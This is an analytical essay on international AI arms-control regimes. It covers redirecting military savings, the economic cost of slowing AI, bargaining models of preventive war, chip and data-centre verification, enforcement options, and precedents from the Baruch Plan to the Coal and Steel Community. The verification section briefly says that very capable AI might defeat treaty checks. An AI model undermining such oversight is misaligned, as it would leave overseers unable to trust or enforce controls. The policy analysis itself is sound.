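In December 2021, more than 50 Nobel laureates proposed a way to redirect military spending to other problems. Their open letter, coordinated by the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Matteo Smerlak, asked all UN members to negotiate a joint cut in military spending of 2% a year for five years. Because rivals would cut together, the balance between them would hold and each would face a smaller threat. Half of the savings would go to a global fund under UN supervision for pandemics, climate change and extreme poverty, as Common Dreams' *Demanding 'Global Peace Dividend,' Nobel Laureates Call for 2% Cut* (2021) and InterAcademy Partnership's *Global peace dividend* set out.

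Five cuts of 2% would leave spending 9.6% lower, so the laureates were in effect proposing an s of about 10% and an a of 50%. The world was then spending nearly $2 trillion a year on its armed forces, so the savings would have reached about $190 billion a year by the fifth year, with half going to the fund. The laureates hoped for a total of up to $1 trillion by 2030. That would have been realistic if governments had started in 2022 and then kept spending at the lower level, since the first five years would have saved only about $580 billion.

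Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine little more than two months after the letter, and world military spending has risen every year since. SIPRI researcher Xiao Liang expects the growth to continue "through 2026 and beyond", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Global military spending reaches record $2.89 trillion in 2025*. It is hard to know whether the plan would have got further without the war. But it depended on rivals trusting one another to keep cutting, and an AI regime would face the same difficulty.

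AI treaties could still copy the proposal's practice of specifying both the share of the savings to redirect and the fund that would receive it. Miotti's draft treaty includes a promise to distribute AI's benefits but doesn't specify a sum. The table shows how much difference such a clause could make by applying the formula to American and Chinese military spending, without subtracting the regime's costs. It uses the Cold War estimate as a high value for s and the laureates' 50% as a high value for a.

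| Share of military spending that the regime ends (s) | Amount redirected if a is 20% | Amount redirected if a is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.6 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 10% | $26 billion | $65 billion |
| 22% | $57 billion | $142 billion |

The best case in the table is only 11% of the $1.3 trillion target, but it would cover most of the $163 billion gap between what developed countries mobilised in 2024 and the $300 billion goal. The true gap is somewhat smaller because the new goal counts more lending by development banks. To reach the best case, an AI agreement would have to ease tensions as much as the end of the Cold War did, and governments would have to be far more generous with the savings.

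### Why private AI investment is different

A government that cancels a warship can spend the money on flood defences, but it doesn't have the same control over Amazon's budget. Companies invest in AI because they expect to profit. In 2025, Amazon's finance chief described AI as a "massive opportunity" with the potential for strong long-term returns, CFO Dive reported.

Much of this investment would probably continue without a race. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Competition may affect how quickly companies build more than how much they eventually build. On Amazon's October earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes, management conceded that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years. A regime that slowed the race could therefore postpone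 a lot of investment without permanently freeing the money for other uses.

Money that companies did not spend on AI would go back to their owners and lenders. The four companies that invest most in AI had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after investment, over the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If they built fewer data centres, they could raise dividends, buy back shares or borrow less. Lenders could then offer the money to other borrowers, who might or might not use it for climate projects.

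Governments would receive part of the freed money through taxes. Suppose a regime cut the four companies' AI investment by 20%, from $550 billion to $440 billion, and the $110 billion went back to investors. If governments taxed those payments at 20%, they would collect $22 billion. If they spent a fifth of that on shared problems, it would come to $4.4 billion, so a, the share of the freed money spent on those problems, would be only 4%. Governments would also lose the tax on any profits that the cancelled data centres would have made.

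Climate projects can earn profits too, so some of the money could reach them without a government decision. Thwaites notes that global climate finance, which includes domestic and private investment, reached $2 trillion in 2024. Investors who left AI might help pay for wind farms and power lines, but they would still choose projects with good returns, which are harder to find in the poorest countries. Low-income countries received just $9.6 billion of the climate finance that developed countries mobilised in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Adaptation is also hard to fund this way, because a sea wall, for example, earns no revenue from the people it protects.

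### Chips, electricity, engineers and attention

When one buyer needs fewer chips, prices fall and other buyers can afford more without a new budget. The reverse happened in the 2026 memory-chip shortage, when AI data centres bought so much memory that prices rose for everyone. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's capital budget to the increase. Phones and computers need memory too, so a regime that reduced demand from data centres could make phones cheaper and help more people in poorer countries get online.

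Ending the race would free fewer resources than the spending figures suggest. Chip prices have risen during the shortage, so cutting companies' data-centre budgets by $25 billion would release fewer chips than the same sum bought before it. Manufacturers would need time to switch from the specialised memory in AI servers to the kinds that phones use, and they might cancel new factories if prices fell far enough. Phone makers would also have little use for the most advanced AI processors.

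Electricity is harder to move. Power that a data centre in Virginia no longer needed could lower bills for its neighbours or let a utility close an old plant, but it could not supply a school in Malawi. A regime would free electricity for poorer countries only where data centres compete for it with local homes and businesses. It might free electrical equipment more widely, because a transformer that a data centre developer does not buy can go to a grid on another continent.

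Engineers can move more easily than electric power, but their skills do not suit every problem. Someone who designs AI systems could work on weather forecasting or new materials after some retraining. They could also go into finance or advertising if those jobs paid better, so a climate institute would still need money to hire them. The regime would also need some of these engineers as inspectors, because inspectors would have to understand the systems they inspected.

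Leaders' attention is the scarcest of these resources, and a regime would use a lot of it before freeing any. Heads of government would have to negotiate the rules, persuade their legislatures and deal with disputes over compliance. If the treaty worked, AI might eventually become a matter for specialists, as international air safety mostly is, but a treaty that kept breaking down could take more of leaders' time than the race does.

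More attention would not necessarily produce a climate deal either. COP31 was the longest climate summit in history and still ended without a pact. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Countries disagreed over what to do and who should pay, and longer talks could not settle that by themselves. Experts told Gabbatiss that global conflict, tight budgets and the rise of the far right were making governments less willing to pledge climate money. Lasting peace would help with conflict and perhaps with budgets, but not with the rise of the far right.

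### What slowing AI would cost

The regime's cost, C, has two parts. One is the cost of running it, including inspectors, laboratories and staff. If that came to $2 billion a year, it would use up little of the $60 billion in the first example, but most of the $2.6 billion that the regime redirects in the table's lowest case.

The other part, which could be much larger, is that a regime that slows AI also delays whatever AI would have added to medicine, science and incomes. This loss should be compared with the full $300 billion that governments save in the first example, because taxpayers also benefit from the money that isn't spent on shared problems. That saving is about 0.26% of world output, so if the slowdown reduced output by more than that, the world would lose more income than it saved on weapons.

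If AI would otherwise add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a one-year delay would leave output about 0.5% lower in each later year until the delayed technology caught up. That is a loss of around $580 billion a year at today's prices. If AI added only a tenth of a point, the loss would be about $115 billion a year, well below the military savings. The evidence on AI and growth is still too limited to rule out either figure. A halt lasting many years would cost more than either estimate, while narrow rules on testing might cost very little.

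Delaying AI would mean less progress on some of the same problems that the savings are supposed to help solve. It might hold back better batteries or cheaper vaccines, for example. A regime could limit this loss by allowing specialised AI for such work while restricting the most dangerous general systems, much as Tegmark proposes.

These costs must also be weighed against the danger the regime is meant to reduce. If a disaster would destroy a year's world output, and a slowdown lowered its yearly chance by half a percentage point, the expected benefit would be about $580 billion a year. That would offset the whole loss in the first growth example and is nearly ten times the $60 billion that might reach shared problems. Whether slowing AI is worthwhile therefore depends much more on its effects on safety and growth than on the military savings.

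## Would an AI regime make peace last?

An AI regime could weaken one important cause of war, a state's fear that its rival will soon be much stronger. It would have to slow the shift in power and prevent the state most likely to pull ahead from leaving the regime. Inspectors could already do some of the checking this requires, but they would struggle to find small hidden data centres. Even a regime that worked would leave other causes of war in place, above all disputes over territory.

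### Why states fight when war is costly

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Leaders who can foresee the likely result of a war should therefore be able to agree on something close to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. War is then worth 0.4 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

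One reason for failure is hidden information. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than their rivals do, and they can gain by bluffing. If the first state privately put its chance of winning at 70%, it would refuse anything below 0.6. A rival that put the first state's chance at 40% would offer no more than 0.5, so the two could not agree. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians badly underestimated Japan's army. Japan could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and revealing the war plan in full might have ruined it.

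The second reason is the commitment problem. German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but it would have had a strong incentive to break that promise later. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

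The third reason is a prize that the two sides cannot divide, such as a throne. Fearon found this less convincing, because states can usually add other concessions to a deal, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these cases are really commitment problems. Two states could both expect to do better by tossing a coin for the prize than by fighting, but nothing would make the loser respect the result.

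### How fast AI progress could make bargaining harder

Satellite pictures show roughly how many tanks a country has and how large its data centres are. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that they do not show which algorithms those data centres run. Outsiders will know even less if companies keep their best models for internal use. Two governments could therefore agree on how many chips each side has and still disagree about who is ahead in AI.

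Researchers disagree about whether speed makes this worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. If so, a faster, more open race could be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger because hurried rivals cut corners, as in the racing model. If Kreps is right, a regime that slowed AI development without making it more open could prolong the most dangerous period.

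Countries can divide the profits from AI, access to the models and a say in their use, as Forethought's design does, even though only one country can be first. The difficulty is making sure that the leading country keeps sharing, so this too becomes a commitment problem.

That problem could be unusually severe if superintelligence made the winner too strong for anyone to punish. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They describe two obstacles:

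- Power shifts. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government with aggressive plans could therefore behave well until it had the advantage.
- Type shifts. Governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. A rival may trust the current president and still fear the next one, or fear what great power would do to either.

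Patell and Guest doubt that public promises would be enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Actions that make aggression difficult or impossible would be more convincing, but the strongest of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure that AI could give anyone such an advantage, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

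### A worked example of preventive war

Fearon's model shows how a shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is bluffing. Suppose states A and B divide an income of 1 each year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, and the war costs each side 0.1 a year. A has a 50% chance of winning today, but B's AI programme will cut that to 20% next year. Both states value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's.

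If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year. If it waits, B will need to leave it only 0.1 a year, which is all that A could then expect from fighting (0.2 − 0.1). The most B can do to prevent an attack is to hand over the entire flow this year. At this discount rate, the current year makes up a tenth of the value of all years and the later years make up the rest, so the average yearly value of peace to A is at most

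0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A attacks. B would gladly promise to be more generous next year, but A has no reason to believe it.

If a regime slowed B's programme so that A would still have a 45% chance of winning next year, A could then count on 0.35 a year, and peace would be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415 to A. That is better than war, so A would not attack.

The regime can let the balance of power shift, as long as it shifts slowly. A stays at peace if its chance of winning a war next year is at least 43%, which allows a drop of almost seven percentage points from 50%. In this model, even a fall from 50% to 20% would not cause a war if it were spread evenly over five years, at six points a year, because B could compensate A along the way. Powell likewise found that the different kinds of commitment problem all involve large, rapid shifts in power. This supports slowing AI down, even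 if nobody can stop it.

If A expects nothing to change unless B's programme succeeds, a chance of success above 22% is enough to make A attack. Trust can partly offset this incentive. Suppose B promises to keep giving A half of the flow after B becomes stronger. If the programme is certain to succeed, A must be at least 58% confident in that promise to stay at peace. If the programme has a 50% chance of success, 42% confidence is enough, which fits Patell and Guest's point about uncertainty.

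Powell also describes how an arms race can cause war without any shift in power. States may fight because deterring each other forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If A and B stayed equally strong but each had to spend 0.15 a year on the race, peace would be worth 0.35 to each and a war that ended the race would be worth 0.4. Cutting that spending to 0.05 would make peace the better choice. The argument gives good theoretical support to the idea that ending a race can prevent a war. It applies less clearly to AI, because much of the spending on AI earns a profit.

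### What nuclear weapons change

The example assumes that war causes fairly small losses. If each side's losses from war were 0.4 a year or more, A would not attack even if it expected its chance of winning to fall to 20%. A nuclear war would cause far larger losses than that.

In an essay for Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to remove this restraint. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, without ever being able to test the operation. Even if the attacker had a near-perfect missile shield, the other country could still smuggle bombs in. Nuclear weapons already protect North Korea from countries with much larger economies, so Fearon does not expect wealth from AI to let one nuclear power conquer another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities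 Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes a greater risk.

However, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were impossible. He thinks a major war would be the easiest kind to deter because the damage it would do is obvious. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are cheaper and easier to deny, and they could escalate. An AI regime would therefore probably do more to prevent small attacks on data centres, and the crises that might follow, than to prevent a deliberate nuclear war.

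### Keeping the stronger state from leaving

The regime in the example protects A by holding B back, which gives B a reason to leave. B can take at most 0.65 of the flow each year inside the regime, but could take 0.9 if it secretly pulled ahead. B will stay only if the others are likely enough to catch it in time and the consequences of being caught are severe enough.

| If the others catch B in time | B's yearly income afterwards | Chance of being caught needed to keep B in |
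|---|---|---|
| B returns to the rules without a penalty | 0.65 | 100% |
| B returns and faces sanctions costing 0.1 a year | 0.55 | 71% |
| A attacks before B has become stronger | 0.45 | 56% |

Without a penalty, B has nothing to lose by trying. Threatening war lets the regime work with less detection, but it brings back the danger the regime was supposed to remove. Members could also pay B to stay. If benefits from membership raised its income to 0.75, the sanctions in the second row would leave it with 0.65, and a 60% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

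Fearon's article offers some encouragement, because a rising state may want to limit its own strength if that prevents an attack. For this reason, states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. B would accept limits on its AI more readily if it believed that A would otherwise attack than if it thought its programme was safe.

### What inspectors can and cannot check

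*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country has no undeclared large-scale computing. To do this, they would need to track chips, find data centres, and learn what developers train and deploy in them.

New chips are the easiest to track. Besides ASML, chipmaking depends on one company, TSMC, for almost all advanced processors and on three others for the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore expect that members could track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, or stop production if they could not. They considered only whether this is technically possible, not whether governments would agree to it.

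Existing chips are harder to locate. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It used public information and looked only at large sites, so governments could find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden computing power would be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips.

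How much this matters depends on the limit in the treaty. If each of those 10,000 chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site just small enough to escape the satellites could pass Miotti's ceiling of 10^24 operations in three days. It would need about eight years to pass Forethought's limit of 10^27. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds a year, then two years from now the same site could take less than 11 months to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^27 operations today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping track of the chips themselves, because finding secret data centres looks difficult. If members tracked all new chips from the start, they would need to search for hidden ones only once.

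Inspectors at a known data centre would need to find out what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers have measured this where operators cooperate, and have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs broke the rules, inspectors would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, or about five false alarms for every violation caught. They would need a second method to tell these apart, such as rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the results match.

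Researchers are developing better instruments. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current of an Nvidia H200 chip during ordinary use and while it secretly trained a model, to test whether such measurements could be used to check declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that rival states could both trust to copy data passing through a data centre's network for later checking. Meters built into chips would be harder to fool, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. An agreement signed now could not rely on them until about 2032 at the earliest.

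Checking deployed models would also be difficult. If a rule allowed companies to release a model only after it passed safety tests, inspectors would have to confirm that the model the public is using is the one that passed. They could rerun a sample of its answers, but AI models do not always produce the same output twice. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to control this variation. They think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could begin with little preparation, but the technical methods could probably be evaded until researchers make much more progress.

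Inspections could also expose secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to tell them apart would also see things that a rival could exploit. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by using separate hardware. This would make armies easier to monitor but do little to stop one country from pulling ahead in civilian research that it could later use for war.

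### How members could answer a violation

In the same collection, Brundage proposes a range of responses with clear triggers. A country that broke the rules could first lose access to new chips and cloud computing, then face tariffs, financial sanctions or a trade embargo. Military action would be reserved for extreme and immediate threats. Graded penalties are easier to believe than a threat of war over every broken rule, but the table shows that milder penalties work only with better detection.

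Members could also switch off the chips. If a treaty required countries to gather them in monitored buildings, inspectors could cut the power to a whole site from one place, but only while the host government let them in. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Remote switches could avoid this problem, but whoever controlled them could use them for blackmail, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve their use.

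The most believable response may be for the other members to restart their own AI programmes, because that would be in their interest. This works best if they have halted their programmes, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests, rather than dismantled them. The timing of the response matters as much as its severity, because the six months' notice in Miotti's draft treaty protects the remaining members only if they can catch up or impose penalties before the departing country gets far ahead.

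Progress in AI may also make cheating easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that very capable AI cannot defeat. A regime that allowed AI to keep improving would have to improve its inspections at the same pace.

### What the record of arms races shows

Statistical studies of arms races usually look at which serious disputes between states led to war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came with an arms race, but only 3 of the 71 that did not.

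That gap is misleadingly large because Wallace counted each pair of countries in the two world wars separately, so a few big wars supplied most of the cases. Paul Diehl counted them differently in 1983 and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual military build-up led to war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data did not follow such a build-up. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison identified arms races between long-standing rivals without first selecting pairs that were already in a dispute, and still found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. Susan Sample's work suggests that the link between build-ups and war was stronger among major powers before the nuclear age.

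None of these studies can fully separate cause from effect. States buy weapons when they expect a war, so an arms race may be a result of the risk of war as well as a cause. Comparing rivals only with other rivals helps, but those that race may still have been more hostile to begin with. Most of the evidence also concerns armies and navies, and an AI race between private companies might affect the risk of war differently.

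The evidence on arms control is thinner. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made its members less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for countries with little interest in them being more willing to join. This is evidence that a treaty can limit a weapon, but it doesn't show that limiting the weapon prevents war. Great powers have signed too few arms control treaties for a good statistical test, and they often sign when relations are already improving, as the United States and the Soviet Union did near the end of the Cold War.

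The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that arms limits may not last. It restricted the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan and others for more than a decade. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and in 1941 it attacked the United States. The treaty may have delayed a naval race, but it did not settle the two countries' conflict over China and the Pacific.

### Causes of war that a regime would leave in place

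Fearon calls territory probably the main issue over which states fight. Territory can create its own commitment problem, because land is often a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. The war that followed did not arise from a new technology, and limits on weapons research would not have reassured the Finns.

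The most dangerous territorial dispute today also involves AI, since the chipmaker TSMC is based in Taiwan. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI race and would outlast it. A war there could also wreck the regime, because the plan for tracking new chips depends on inspectors having access to TSMC's factories.

Other shifts in power would continue. A country can overtake its rival through faster economic growth or better missiles, and the rival may have the same reason to attack as A did in the example. Leaders can also start wars because they misjudge the odds or because other people will suffer the losses. RAND researchers describe six ways AI might lead to a major war, though they think it is unlikely to cause one directly. Limits on frontier development would mainly address sudden shifts in power and the preventive attacks they might provoke. They would do less about cheap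 drones that reduce an aggressor's losses, bad advice from military software, or a government that picks a fight abroad to distract people who have lost their jobs to AI.

A rough calculation shows how far an AI regime could fall short of lasting peace. Suppose the chance of a war between major powers is 1% a year, a fifth of that risk comes from the AI race, and a regime halves that part. The yearly risk falls to 0.9%, and the chance of at least one such war within 50 years falls from 39% to 36%. If the AI race accounted for four-fifths of the risk, the 50-year chance would still be 26%. Nobody knows the true shares, but either reduction could save millions of lives.

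## Earlier attempts to pool a strategic technology

Countries have pooled strategic technologies with allies, but never with their main rival. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on joint control of atomic energy in 1946, and the later nuclear bargain mostly restrained countries without the bomb. France and West Germany pooled coal and steel, and Western countries built a shared satellite network. In both cases the United States already protected most of the members.

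### The plan to own the atom

Early in 1946, the US State Department asked five consultants, including Barnard and Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, they rejected a treaty under which countries would run their own reactors and admit inspectors. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended.

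The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and would build and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such mine or plant run by anyone else would be illegal, whatever its purpose, so finding one would be a warning, or "red light".

The Authority would also do research, including on explosives. Barnard and colleagues thought that an agency with only police powers would attract weaker staff and soon know too little to recognise new dangers. Countries and companies could still run safer reactors on fuel leased from the Authority, which the consultants expected to supply about half of all atomic power.

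The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that, if one country seized the plants on its soil, others could take over the plants on theirs and not fall behind. Forethought's AI project would put half of its computing power outside the United States for a similar reason. This safeguard protects only the countries that host plants or computing power worth seizing.

The United States would hand over its bombs, plants and know-how in stages. The Soviet Union would give up the chance to build its own bomb and let foreign geologists survey its territory. Barnard and colleagues argued that Washington would give up less than it seemed, because other countries would probably catch up within five to twenty years anyway. They did not say when the United States should stop making bombs.

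### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the official American version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. He warned that a country seizing a plant might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

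Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain.

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan probably mattered more than the veto, though the two sides argued a great deal about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the only real answer to a serious violation was the threat of war, which no veto could prevent. The plan began with a survey of uranium, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

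An example shows why this order was hard to accept. Suppose Soviet leaders valued completed international control at 50 units, an ordinary arms race at 30, and a race after revealing their secrets at 0. They would agree to start only if they thought the United States was at least 60% likely to finish the process. If both sides disclosed a little at a time, so that a breakdown still left the Soviet Union with 20 units, a 33% chance would be enough. The United States risked little in the early stages, so it could start with almost no trust.

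The Commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, because they thought it could deter a larger Soviet army in Europe and expected their lead to last. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The Soviet Union would have seen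 any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival.

An arms race followed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the two countries went from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Some Americans treated the plan as a reason for war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union to accept the plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

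That was an argument for preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that American officials resisted it partly because they underestimated Soviet progress, and that accurate intelligence might have made an attack more likely.

The plan also had technical flaws. Its drafters believed they could "denature" fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs, which turned out to be impossible. They also thought uranium was rare, but according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), it had proved much more abundant by the 1950s, which made control of every mine unworkable. Even if Stalin had signed, the regime might have lost its main check within ten years.

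### Atoms for Peace and the nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered a smaller deal, Atoms for Peace. The United States would keep its weapons but share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to deposit uranium with an international agency, which would lend it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but suppliers mostly preferred to deal directly with their customers, so the agency became an inspector of material that others owned.

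Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

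The International Atomic Energy Agency itself provides only modest benefits. Its technical cooperation fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, has a target of roughly €90 million a year and serves about 150 countries and territories. The average of about €600,000 each is enough to train cancer specialists or help breed hardier crops, but hardly enough to persuade a government that fears attack to give up nuclear weapons. For countries such as Japan and West Germany, American military protection was worth far more.

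For two decades, inspectors focused on the material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

Civilian nuclear help sometimes made it easier to build nuclear weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1945 and 2000, and argued in 2009 that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. The help trained their scientists and made a bomb look cheaper and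 more achievable.

Other researchers doubted that ordinary civilian help had this effect. Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger came from sensitive assistance, such as help with bomb designs or with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. A government that already wanted a bomb might also seek civilian agreements as cover, so the agreements could be a sign of its plans rather than their cause. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. Such programmes draw attention from foreign intelligence services and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

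These findings are easier to reconcile if the type of help matters. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle was linked to weapons programmes. That is a much narrower warning than one about all nuclear aid, which includes equipment such as radiotherapy machines that gives a country little help in building a bomb.

AI is harder to divide in this way. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered a public-private body that would spread access to advanced AI, and cited the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for an institution that holds a dangerous technology. They warned that the body might be unable to share its systems widely because a general-purpose system can have both peaceful and military uses. The nuclear record therefore supports sharing specialised tools, such as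 a system that reads X-rays, more than it supports handing over a frontier model.

The bargain, along with alliances and pressure from both superpowers, helped limit the number of nuclear states. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty did not end the arms race between the superpowers, though, and peace between them rested on mutual assured destruction. Their arsenals kept growing until the 1980s, by which time the world had produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons, according to Summerscales.

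### The European Coal and Steel Community

Coal and steel were the raw materials of the two world wars, and Germany's Ruhr valley was Western Europe's main centre for both. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and Germany place all their coal and steel production under a common authority. He said this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Neither country could easily rearm in secret if a shared body watched the industries that rearming required.

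France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in 1951. They pooled the power to regulate these industries, while the existing owners kept their mines and mills. A High Authority of nine people could tax production, fine companies, forbid subsidies and cartels, and lend money for investment. It could also demand information from companies and send officials to check it. Its members could not take instructions from governments. A court settled disputes.

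Each main member gained an immediate benefit. The Western Allies still limited West Germany's steel output and supervised the Ruhr, and joining the Community helped end those controls. France gained secure access to the German coal that its steelworks needed. Belgium's expensive mines received subsidies funded partly by a levy on cheaper German and Dutch coal. The Community also paid to retrain miners who lost their jobs.

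In practice the High Authority was weaker than its powers suggested. In 1959, when cheap oil and imported coal had left European mines with large unsold stocks, it asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the governments refused. The Community's members merged the High Authority into a broader European Commission in 1967, and the treaty expired in 2002. By then coal and steel mattered much less to a country's military strength than they had in 1950.

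France and Germany have not fought since, but historians disagree about how much credit the Community deserves. Alan Milward thought its members mainly pursued national economic goals, and that it settled Franco-German questions normally left to a peace treaty. John Gillingham found that it never managed the two industries as its founders had planned, though he considered the agreement a diplomatic breakthrough.

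Other explanations begin with American power. The Allies had defeated and divided Germany, and the western occupation did not formally end until 1955. The United States provided about $13 billion in Marshall aid and committed to defending Western Europe through NATO. With American troops stationed in Germany, France could let German industry recover without fearing another invasion.

As a rough comparison, Britain, Norway and Denmark belonged to NATO but not to the Community, and none came close to war with West Germany. Pooling coal and steel was therefore probably not necessary for peace. NATO membership was not always enough to secure peace, since Greece and Turkey nearly went to war over Cyprus in 1974. All six founders of the Community were in NATO by 1955, so nobody can fully separate the effects of the two memberships.

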